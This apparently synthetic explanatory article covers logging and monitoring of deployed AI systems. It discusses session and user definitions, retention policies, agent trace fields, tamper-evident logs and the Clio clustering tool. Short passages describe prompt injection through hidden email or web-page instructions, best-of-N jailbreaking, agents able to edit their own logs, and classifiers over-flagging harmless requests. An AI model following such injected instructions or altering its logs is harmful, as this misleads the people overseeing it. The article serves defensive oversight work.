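# Exploratory logging of deployed AI interactions, and defining sessions and users after the data are collected

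## What a log records and what is decided later

Firms that run AI models for other people keep interaction logs, which are stored records of events between users, AI systems and tools in real use. A chatbot's log holds users' questions and the model's answers. An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a browser or a command line, so its log also holds the commands it issued and the results. Developers and outside researchers use these logs to look for misuse, find out why a system failed and estimate how often it does something it should not.

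Most questions about safety concern something larger than a single log entry, such as a person, a visit or a piece of agent work. For example, a developer may want to know how many people asked for help with an intrusion, in what share of visits the model refused, or how often a piece of agent work ends in an action nobody authorised. To answer these questions, somebody has to decide which entries belong together, and developers often decide only after collecting the data. Web analysts have had the same problem since the 1990s. They collect page requests first and argue afterwards about what counts as one visit.

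### Events and their fields

An event is one timestamped entry in a log. It can be a message, a call to a model, a tool call (a model's request to run a tool) or, in some products, a single keystroke. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, uses "log" for any records produced by using an AI system. These include the model's inputs and outputs, what its environment returned (such as the output of a command), and metadata such as times and error codes.

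Each event has at least a time and an identifier. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out a format for logs of agent runs, requires both, along with the kind of event. The account field holds the credential under which the event arrived, and the content field holds the text of the prompt or the reply. A model field gives the name of the model, and some logs have two. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft industry standard for records of model calls, has one field for the model a customer requested ("gpt-4") and another for the version that produced the reply ("gpt-4-0613").

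For tool calls, the log also needs to record how events are linked. In *Agentic process evidence*, the request and the result are separate events with a shared identifier, and a parent-event field identifies the earlier event that triggered the current one. The logging framework in *AgentTrace* (2026) gives every event its own identifier and a common one for the whole run, so an analyst can put nested steps back in order. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) extends the idea across agents. When one agent hands work to another, the record includes who made the request, what authority they passed on and a digital fingerprint of the requesting event.

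Few logs have all of this. Under the OpenTelemetry standard, software is expected to record a conversation identifier only when it has one readily available. Message content is left out unless the operator opts in, and the standard includes a warning that this content probably contains personal information. Even a completed field can be wrong. According to the standard, the recorded model provider may differ from the actual one because requests can pass through an intermediary.

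### Recording, grouping, counting

Producing a safety figure takes three steps. Software records events, an analyst groups them into units, and the analyst then counts the units or calculates what share have some property. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide their survey of 90 studies into similar stages (logging, structuring and mining) and trace how gaps at one stage limit later stages.

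The unit of analysis is the thing the analyst counts. It can be a single event, but more often it is one of these:

- A session is a group of events that the analyst treats as one continuous stretch of use. The commonest way to draw the line is an inactivity threshold, a length of gap after which the next event opens a new session.
- A user is the person or organisation taken to be behind a set of events. An account is weaker evidence than it looks, because one account may serve one person, a whole office or a program.
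- An agent episode is the part of an agent's recorded work that the analyst counts as one piece. It may cover a single trajectory (the ordered record of an agent's model calls, tool calls and results) or several.

Usage varies a good deal, particularly for "session". *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) lists three meanings from research on web search: a set of queries that serve one need, a series of successive queries, and a short unbroken period of searching and reading. It uses "session" for the third and "task" for the first. A person can pursue several tasks in one sitting, or one task over a week. *Agentic process evidence* defines an "agentic session" as one agent run or conversation, however long the pauses in it. Two teams that report session counts may therefore be counting different things.

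Sessions are easy to define in a laboratory test because the experimenter starts and stops each attempt. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses one record per episode and sets the denominators of its measures by criteria fixed in advance, regardless of the episode's outcome. It counts an event as executed only if the record points to evidence for it, such as a tool call. Sessions and users are harder to define in deployed systems, where people stop and come back later, share passwords and leave agents running overnight.

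### Looking before testing

Exploratory analysis means looking for patterns in data without a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Confirmatory analysis means testing a hypothesis whose measures and units the analyst fixed before examining the test data. A team is exploring if it reads a few hundred logs of a coding agent and notices that file deletions seem to follow long pauses. If the team then writes down what counts as a pause, a deletion and an episode, and checks the pattern against next month's logs, it is doing confirmatory work.

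The main reason to record before knowing what to look for is that agents do things nobody predicted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument for tests of agents in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, since even careful evaluators fail to foresee every shortcut. One of their examples is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent plays a customer-service clerk and a simulated customer makes requests. They searched the logs for tasks that almost every agent failed and that the more capable agents failed relatively more often, which would be odd if the tasks were sound. Model-based graders and then the researchers reviewed the suspect tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the test's 50 tasks, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. With those 25 removed, the average share of tasks that an agent could solve five times out of five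 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Dubois and colleagues mention a smaller case in a footnote. Error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark printed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the model a clue that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later. An evaluator who had kept the scores but discarded the error messages could not have found the problem in their logs.

Both cases come from tests with no real customers, so keeping everything did not compromise anyone's privacy. For deployed agents, the argument for keeping everything rests more on the need to investigate accidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers by default keep complete inputs and outputs, from the model and from the software around it, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft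 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. The public advisories describe the flaw but omit the details needed to pinpoint why the system complied. An investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, and cannot tell in advance which of them will matter. Ezell and colleagues accept that storage costs and privacy are reasons to keep less.

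Exploratory analysis supports weaker conclusions. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, explain that in psychology, when the same data both suggest a hypothesis and test it, the test is no longer independent of the hypothesis, and false positives multiply. Logs add another source of error because the analyst also chooses how to define a session or a user. Somebody who tries twenty inactivity thresholds and reports the one at which misuse appears to rise has found very little, and may not realise it. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that people can unintentionally present an exploratory finding as a confirmed one, through hindsight or a wish to be right.

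A log that already exists can still be used for a proper test. Mertens and Krypotos suggest that researchers register their plan before asking for access to the data. In their view, once someone has analysed even a single relevant variable, further work on that dataset is, strictly speaking, exploratory. A safety team could explore the March log, write down its definitions, and then test them on an April log that nobody on the team has opened.

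Some safety questions can be answered without the test. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the aim is to find dangerous actions, a few verified incidents may be enough, and the analyst should worry mostly about missing some. If a coding agent deleted a customer's database, that is true whichever session the deletion is assigned to. How sessions and users are defined does matter for measuring how often such deletions happen.

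### Five events counted by hand

An example log has one account and five events, at 09:00, 09:04, 09:50, 10:00 and 19:00. The gaps between neighbouring events are 4 minutes, 46 minutes, 10 minutes and 9 hours.

With a 30-minute inactivity threshold, the analyst splits the day at the 46-minute gap and the 9-hour gap, which gives three sessions. A 60-minute threshold splits it only at the 9-hour gap, which gives two, and a 24-hour threshold gives one. Web analytics has traditionally used 30 minutes, and Halfaker and colleagues argue for an hour, but the analyst cannot tell from the five times alone which is better.

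Now suppose we learn that the account belongs to Anna. At 09:00 she started an agent on a task, and at 09:04 she added an instruction. Her colleague Ben, who shares the account, asked the model questions at 09:50 and 10:00 without using an agent. At 19:00, Anna's agent resumed the morning's task with nobody at the keyboard.

The number of users goes from one to two. The agent's events count as Anna's, because a user here is the person or organisation behind the events, and Anna is behind the agent. Each user's sessions now have to be counted separately. Anna's events fall at 09:00, 09:04 and 19:00, with a gap of 9 hours 56 minutes before the last, and Ben's are ten minutes apart. A 30-minute cutoff still gives three sessions. A 60-minute cutoff gives three instead of two, because the single morning session had combined events from two people. A 24-hour cutoff gives two instead of one.

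An analyst who wants sessions to measure human activity might leave out the 19:00 event, which gives two sessions at every threshold. The number of agent episodes depends on another choice. Anna's agent has one episode if the analyst counts tasks, and two if the analyst counts runs from start to stop.

| Reading of the log | Users | Sessions at 30 min | Sessions at 60 min | Sessions at 24 h | Agent episodes |
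|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account taken as one user | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cannot tell from times and account |
| Anna and Ben separated, agent's event under Anna | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 by task, 2 by run |
| Anna and Ben separated, agent's event left out of sessions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 by task, 2 by run |

In the 30-minute column, the session count stays at three when the number of users doubles, so an unchanged count after a correction is weak evidence that the original grouping was sound. If the 19:00 event was a harmful command, it is in one of three sessions or in the only session, depending on the row and column.

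### What regrouping cannot repair

All the counts in the table come from the same five events. As long as those events are kept, an analyst can change the threshold or separate the users and count again. If the developer had kept only the start and end times of the two sessions that a 60-minute threshold gives, it could still merge them into the one session that a 24-hour threshold gives. But it could not split them into three, because the start and end times don't record the 46-minute gap within the morning session.

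Separating Anna from Ben required more information than the times and the account. For readers of Wikipedia's websites, Halfaker and colleagues built a substitute identifier from each request's internet address, browser description and language setting. If the log had kept similar details, the analyst might at least have suspected that there were two people. Without them, the analyst can only guess from the content, such as a change of subject or writing style. For the agent, a parent-event field on the 19:00 entry would link it directly to the morning's task, whereas similar wording would only suggest a connection.

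Across the studies they reviewed, Wang and colleagues find that logs usually preserve inputs, outputs and timings, but less often an agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. Where those are missing, later processing can only construct or infer them. One method in their survey, Watson, reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The result may be useful, but the agent never produced it. Such reconstructions can also vary, since the same trace can yield different boundaries with a different model configuration or human annotator. By contrast, a 30-minute threshold applied to the same times always gives the same sessions.

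Some gaps in logs are deliberate. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and contracts may prohibit logging it. *AgentTrace* stores reasoning as a separate event whenever the model separates it from the answer. An investigator can therefore read what an agent wrote before it acted only if the logging system was already designed to record it. Other gaps are accidental. Ezell and colleagues describe a browser-operating agent whose log of screen snapshots may not show whether the agent or its user had agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

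Deleting events has the same effect as never recording them, but it can be harder to spot. If the developer erases Ben's two events, the remaining three give one user and, with a 30-minute cutoff, two sessions. Their times and account field would give no sign that anything was missing.

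## What AI developers record and how long they keep it

An analyst can regroup only the events the developer still has. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish separate retention rules for consumer chat, business products and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model). Nearly all of these rules include a 30-day period, which starts when a message arrives in some products and only when somebody deletes the message in others.

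### Chats, business products and the API

ChatGPT users largely decide how long OpenAI keeps their chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or a workspace's retention policy removes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI had to explain to users how it keeps chats for legal reasons after a court order in its dispute with the New York Times. It may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

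Anthropic's rules for individual customers are similar. It removes deleted chats from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*, and the same rules cover its coding agent, Claude Code, when people use it through a personal account. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats and coding sessions, it can store the data in de-identified form for up to five years, but this applies only to chats they start or resume after turning the setting on.

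According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company usually deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, but business products with a chat history, such as Claude for Work, keep conversations until the customer deletes them.

In its API documentation, OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data. Abuse monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories such as harmful or harmless. Application state is the data a feature needs to store in order to work, and it can last much longer. What OpenAI keeps depends on which feature a programmer uses. For example, a request to transcribe a recording leaves neither kind of data, while a thread in the Assistants API, which stores a conversation for the customer, is kept indefinitely unless the customer deletes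 it.

| Developer | Product | Normal retention | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, saved chats | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | De-identified chats; security or legal need |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | If the user saves the chat |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; 2 years for flagged text, 7 for scores |
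| Anthropic | Business products with saved chats | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | 2 years for flagged text, 7 for scores |
| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days | The same, and files the customer chooses to store |
| OpenAI | API, abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days for most functions | Legal need, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
| OpenAI | API, stored conversations | Until deleted | |

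The API data that Anthropic still has after a month is a skewed sample. If its automated systems flag a request as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Suppose that in early 2028 its analysts adopt a broader definition of misuse and want to know whether such misuse was already rising in late 2026. They could search the flagged requests for cases that meet the new definition, but they could not work out how common these were, because Anthropic would have deleted the unflagged requests, apart from any anonymised data that a customer's contract let it keep. A year later the text of the flagged requests would be gone too, leaving only scores based on the 2026 definition.

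### Zero data retention

Some business customers want the developer to store none of their text. Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI offers this to API customers who get prior approval and accept additional requirements. These customers become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but still lets features store application state.

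Several of OpenAI's API functions, including those for agents, assistants and batch jobs, do not qualify for zero data retention and may store application state even when a customer has it switched on. Data sent to third-party tool servers is subject to their owners' rules. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. Zero data retention also covers only customer content. OpenAI classifies account details, usage statistics and other metadata without content separately, so it may still be able to count a customer's calls without having their text.

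Anthropic did not offer zero data retention for Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 when it released them in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days, including when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stay with the cloud provider.

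Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that text is kept because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A monitor could catch this attack without a month of stored text by keeping a running count of near-identical prompts from each account and discarding the prompts, but its designers would have to know about the attack first. The count would miss a different kind of attack, or the same one spread thinly over 50 accounts, and there would be no stored text to search afterward.

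OpenAI agrees that some misuse shows up only across several interactions, but has looked for a way to detect such misuse without holding the text. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or, in a planned variant, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine related interactions together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem.

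Anthropic announced something similar on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, which customers can store in their own cloud accounts. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. During the transition, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for internal applications, though Anthropic may withdraw the offer.

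OpenAI has reserved the right to end zero data retention for a specific customer and model after written notice. It would then store the text in encrypted logs that people could review only if the law required it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk, it can instead keep the text its classifiers flag and have people review it.

These designs change who can apply a new definition later. A bank that stores its own logs can regroup them as often as it likes. An OpenAI analyst with a new definition of misuse would have the old signals, sorted into the old categories, and could at best rerun an automated check on whatever data customers still stored. A campaign spread across several customers would be harder to reconstruct, because each store would hold only one customer's part.

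### What an agent's activity log holds

Agents leave longer and more varied records than chats do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a personal assistant agent handles a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software around the model, called the scaffolding, first assembles a prompt from the request, the chat history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, and the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to a list of messages. This loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a maximum number of steps. By then the list usually contains the user's messages, the tool calls and results, the model's intermediate reasoning and its visible replies. The user may see only some of this. A timer can also start a run, so the log needs to record whether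 a timer or a user's message started it.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep the inputs and outputs of each component separately. The model's log would include prompts, external information such as web pages, reasoning traces, planned actions and final actions. The scaffolding's log would include the original tool results, the calls it sent out and any filter decisions. If a second model checks the first one's answers, developers would keep its log too.

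The separation is useful when, for example, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding passed on only part of the terminal's error messages. This would look like poor reasoning in the model's log, and an investigator would need the scaffolding's log to find the missing lines. Reasoning traces can help investigate almost any kind of failure, but Ezell and colleagues caution that the traces do not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

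Some useful information is not in the activity log. To reconstruct an incident, investigators need the exact model version and settings such as the random seed. They may also need the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default initial period and extend it when an investigation requires it. They add that developers could keep complete logs for longer in riskier settings even if nothing has gone wrong, for instance where agents help with financial decisions or make purchases through users' accounts. A developer that kept every log from shopping agents for two years, rather than only flagged text, would have the uneventful runs as well as the suspicious ones, and could calculate a rate under a new definition.

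### Where and how to log

Wang and colleagues compare 16 studies of agent logging by where the software records events, what it records and how. The software can record a whole run, single calls to models and tools, or communication between agents. Communication between agents is recorded least consistently. Even when two agents each keep a detailed log of their own work, neither log may link one agent's request to the action the other took.

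Permission records are often missing, which also makes it harder for an analyst to identify users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from a human user to the tool, through the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent and any subagents (agents that the main agent starts for part of the work). The credential on a tool call may belong to any link between the user and the tool. It identifies the software that made the call, but the analyst still has to find out whom the software was acting for.

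Most systems record from within the agent's own software, where the most context is available. A few instead intercept traffic at the software's boundary. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, monitors an agent's encrypted connections and its effects on the operating system from outside the application. It can detect actions that the agent's own logging missed, but someone then has to match each action to a step in the agent's work. Wang and colleagues found few systems that combine the two approaches.

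### Fields that make regrouping possible

The OpenTelemetry format shows what the links look like in practice. It stores each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, as a span with a start and an end time. Spans from the same run share a trace identifier, and each span except the first has its parent's identifier. In an invented run, a main agent starts two subagents and one of them deletes a file:

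| Span | Parent | Trace | Conversation | Start | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | T7 | C3 | 09:00:00.0 | Main agent starts |
| 2 | 1 | T7 | C3 | 09:00:04.1 | Subagent A starts |
| 3 | 1 | T7 | C3 | 09:00:04.2 | Subagent B starts |
| 4 | 2 | T7 | C3 | 09:00:06.0 | Read a web page |
| 5 | 3 | T7 | C3 | 09:00:06.3 | Read an email |
| 6 | 3 | T7 | C3 | 09:00:07.5 | Delete a file |

An analyst can use the trace identifier to count this as one run, or the parent identifiers to count it as the work of three agents. If the main agent resumes the task in the evening, the software may well start a new trace. Only the conversation identifier, if the software recorded one, would then link the two runs.

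The links also depend on every component passing the identifiers along. If a tool server in the middle drops them, whatever happens beyond it looks like a separate run. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can merge as well as branch. A step that combines the work of both subagents would need a reference to each, and a single parent field can hold only one.

None of the fields in the table identifies a person. A company that builds a travel app on a model's API may send requests for 10,000 travellers under one credential, and the model's developer will see one account. To count users, the developer needs the app to attach a stable code for each traveller. A conversation identifier can be enough to find the log of a single incident. Ezell and colleagues note that someone who reports a problem to OpenAI can include one, and OpenAI can then find the right log.

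Precise times matter even where identifiers exist. In the earlier example of five events, a 30-minute threshold puts the 09:50 and 10:00 events in one session. If the software had rounded each time down to the hour, the 09:50 event would be recorded as 09:00 and grouped with the first two events instead. There would still be three sessions, but that event would be in the wrong one.

### Choices that cannot be undone

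Developers with a lot of traffic may keep only a sample. If they choose events at random, they can estimate how often each kind of event occurs. For example, 40 refusals in a 10% sample imply about 400 in the full data. But the same sample has only a one in 100,000 chance (0.1 to the fifth power) of keeping every event in a five-event session. Sampling also lengthens the gaps between recorded events. If a user sends a message every minute and the developer keeps a random tenth, about 4% of the remaining gaps will exceed 30 minutes, and a 30-minute cutoff would treat each of those as the start of a new session.

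Sampling whole accounts avoids this. The developer can turn each account number into a scrambled code and keep everything from the accounts whose codes fall in the lowest 1%. This preserves every session and every longer pattern of use within those accounts. But the method is poor at catching rare events. If 50 accounts take part in an attack, a 1% sample has about a 60% chance of including none of them. The method also breaks up groups of accounts that one person controls.

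Truncating long content saves space but can remove material an investigator may want. For example, if a hidden instruction is at the bottom of a long web page, a log that keeps only the first 1,000 characters of the page would include the agent's odd behaviour but not its cause. If the log also records the original length, the analyst can at least tell that something is missing.

Without parent identifiers, an analyst couldn't be sure what led to the file deletion in the invented run above. The deletion came 1.2 seconds after subagent B read an email and 1.5 seconds after subagent A read a web page. Either the email or the page could have contained a malicious instruction, and the difference in timing is too small to be a good reason for suspecting one over the other. The analyst might guess from the content, but the guess would be least reliable when an attacker had tried to disguise the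 connection.

Developers often replace account numbers with codes to protect users. A keyed hash combines the account number with a secret key, so the same account and key always give the same code. If the developer changes the key every day and destroys the old ones, each account gets a new code each day. A thousand people who return on each of 30 days then produce 30,000 codes, the same number as 30,000 people who each came once, and nobody can later tell the two cases apart from the codes. With one key for the whole retention period, the developer could count returning users, but anyone who obtained the log could also follow them for longer.

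Early deletion limits how far apart two events can be for a developer to link them. Under a strict 30-day rule, a developer never has records of both steps of an attack if they come 40 days apart, unless it flagged the first. Early deletion also limits how far back anyone can trace a newly discovered kind of misuse.

Converting logs into a common format can lose information in the same way. Wang and colleagues warn that converted records may share a structure but still differ in meaning. One system in their survey, FOAP, uses a language model to convert events and also keeps the originals. In tests of a prototype, conversion succeeded less often as the events became more varied, which is a good reason to keep the originals.

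### Logs that an agent can change

A log is weak evidence if the agent under investigation could have edited it. Agents that work with files and commands may be able to access their own logs, and even an agent that isn't malicious might alter them by deleting old files to free up disk space or following an instruction that an attacker hid in an email. Pirch and colleagues tested four personal agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four ran their file access checks at the same privilege level as their input processing. An attacker who takes over the part that reads incoming messages may therefore also get past the check that protects the files, including the log if it is one of them.

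The direct remedy is append-only storage, which lets the agent's software add entries but allows only a separate system with its own credentials to change or remove them. Anthropic applies the same principle to its employees. When an approved reviewer opens a customer's retained conversations, the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot suppress or modify.

Tamper-evident storage makes changes detectable without necessarily preventing them. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and practically any change to the text gives a different one. Each new entry eₙ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

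hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If somebody alters the third entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An agent that could rewrite the entire file could recompute them all, so the logging system has to frequently send the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent cannot reach. The agent could still alter entries added since the last copy without being detected.

A chain protects only the entries that reach the log. If the agent's own software writes them, a compromised agent can omit an action or describe it falsely, and the chain will preserve the incomplete or false record. Recording at the boundary helps because the tool server or operating system can make its own entry for each action.

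Routine deletion doesn't have to break a chain. The logging system can compute a fingerprint of each message's text and build the chain from the fingerprints and times. When the retention period ends, the developer deletes the text and keeps the fingerprints and times. If the log of Anna and Ben's shared account had worked this way, an analyst would still know that there were two entries, at 09:50 and 10:00, after the developer erased what Ben wrote.

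## Finding patterns in logs without a fixed hypothesis

A developer may keep logs without knowing what to look for in them. Staff cannot read millions of conversations, and a search for known kinds of misuse will miss unknown kinds. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses Anthropic's own models to read a large sample of conversations and group them by content. Staff then look through the groups. The announcement, *Clio* (2024), calls this approach "bottom-up" and contrasts it with evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which depend on knowing in advance what to look for.

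Clio can find kinds of misuse that nobody named beforehand, but someone still has to choose the question that the model answers about each conversation, and the groups depend on that question.

### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics or voting.

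The next step is facet extraction, where a facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user's overall request is. The answer must be at most two sentences long and leave out names and other identifying details.

Clio then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 here) that represents the answer's meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "fix a bug in a Python script" and "debug Python code" end up close together even though they share only one word.

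An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats until the assignments settle. It is trying to make this sum small:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, even if it resembles nothing else there. It also produces k clusters whether or not the data fall into k natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues accept that the data don't, because there are no sharp boundaries between kinds of conversation.

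Claude then writes a name and a description for each cluster. It works from 50 random summaries inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the name can distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes neighbourhoods of about 40 similar clusters, proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood and removes duplicates. It then assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match what they received. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level. If nₗ is the number at level l and there are L levels, then

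nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the base and 10 at the top, the number of clusters is multiplied by (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, at each step up, so the middle level has about 100.

Tamkin and colleagues trace several conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats, through all these steps. One of them goes like this:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversation | A user asks how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model |
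| Summary | A request for code or guidance on reducing that load |
| Base cluster | Technical guidance on developing large language models |
| Middle cluster | Implementing and explaining machine learning methods |
| Top cluster | Explaining concepts and solving problems in diverse fields |

A philosophical question about which concepts are real ended up in the same top-level cluster. An analyst who looked only at the top level would learn very little about either conversation.

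In the last step, analysts browse the clusters as a map or a tree and can colour them by another facet, such as language. In ordinary research runs they see cluster names, descriptions and counts, but no conversations. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose description contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting facets.

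Clio also sorted a million conversations from October 2024 into categories. The largest, web and mobile app development, made up over 10% of the conversations. The thousands of smaller clusters included crossword hints, dream interpretation and counting the r's in "strawberry", which few people would have thought to list as categories in advance.

### Testing the clusters against known topics

Real conversations don't come with correct topic labels, so Tamkin and colleagues made a dataset whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals proposed narrower subjects within each topic and wrote opening messages of varying length, tone and language. Claude then continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages.

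Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the topics. The researchers then gave it the list of 20 topics and had it assign each cluster to the best match. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

On real data, Clio also has to generate the list of topics. When Tamkin and colleagues had it do this on the same conversations, most of its categories were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology. The test conversations were probably also more focused than real ones, since each started from a single subject.

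Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs. This figure is more relevant to safety work. Tamkin and colleagues think accuracy fell partly because Claude was evasive, both when it wrote these conversations and when it processed them. Some topics also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

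The results by language, which cover only the ordinary topics, were close. English had the highest accuracy at 95.4%, followed by Ukrainian (95.2%) and Spanish (95.0%). Georgian had the lowest at 92.7%, below Turkish (93.5%) and Afrikaans (93.7%). The other nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese, were between 93.9% and 94.4%. Those nine are effectively tied, because with about 1,300 conversations per language, chance could move each figure by about a percentage point. Claude models both wrote and read the conversations, so accuracy could be lower on real ones, such as those with Georgian teenage slang.

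Anthropic staff also checked samples of real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several topics. They left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

High overall accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate for a rare topic. Suppose that one of 20 topics makes up 0.1% of real traffic, that Clio is 94% accurate, and that its errors are spread evenly across the other topics. About 0.3% of all traffic would then be misassigned to the rare topic. The topic would look four times as common as it is, and about three-quarters of the conversations in it would belong to other topics. This problem could not show up in the synthetic data, because topics there averaged 5%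 of the conversations.

### Coordinated misuse and classifier errors

In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In a third case, accounts were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their format enough to evade simple text matching, but Clio still grouped their conversations because it clusters by meaning.

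In each case, Clio provided the lead, and staff made the decision after looking at the accounts. The cases are good evidence that Clio can find coordinated misuse, but Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so it is unclear how often Clio's leads are false.

Anthropic also used Clio when it was especially unsure what to expect. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had done so. Before that year's US elections, it used Clio to look at conversations related to politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is against its policy.

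Clio can also help check existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked for errors in the clusters where the measures differed.

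Some clusters had many flags but low ratings. The classifiers had flagged people asking for help with their own résumés, possibly because the personal details looked like an attempt to track somebody. They had also flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

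Those two percentages are not detection rates, because some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable. Tamkin and colleagues treat Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. In a check of 200 conversations, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is high but leaves room for error. The comparison also finds mistakes only where the two systems disagree, so if both miss some kind of misuse, its cluster will look harmless on both measures.

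### Later studies with the same tool

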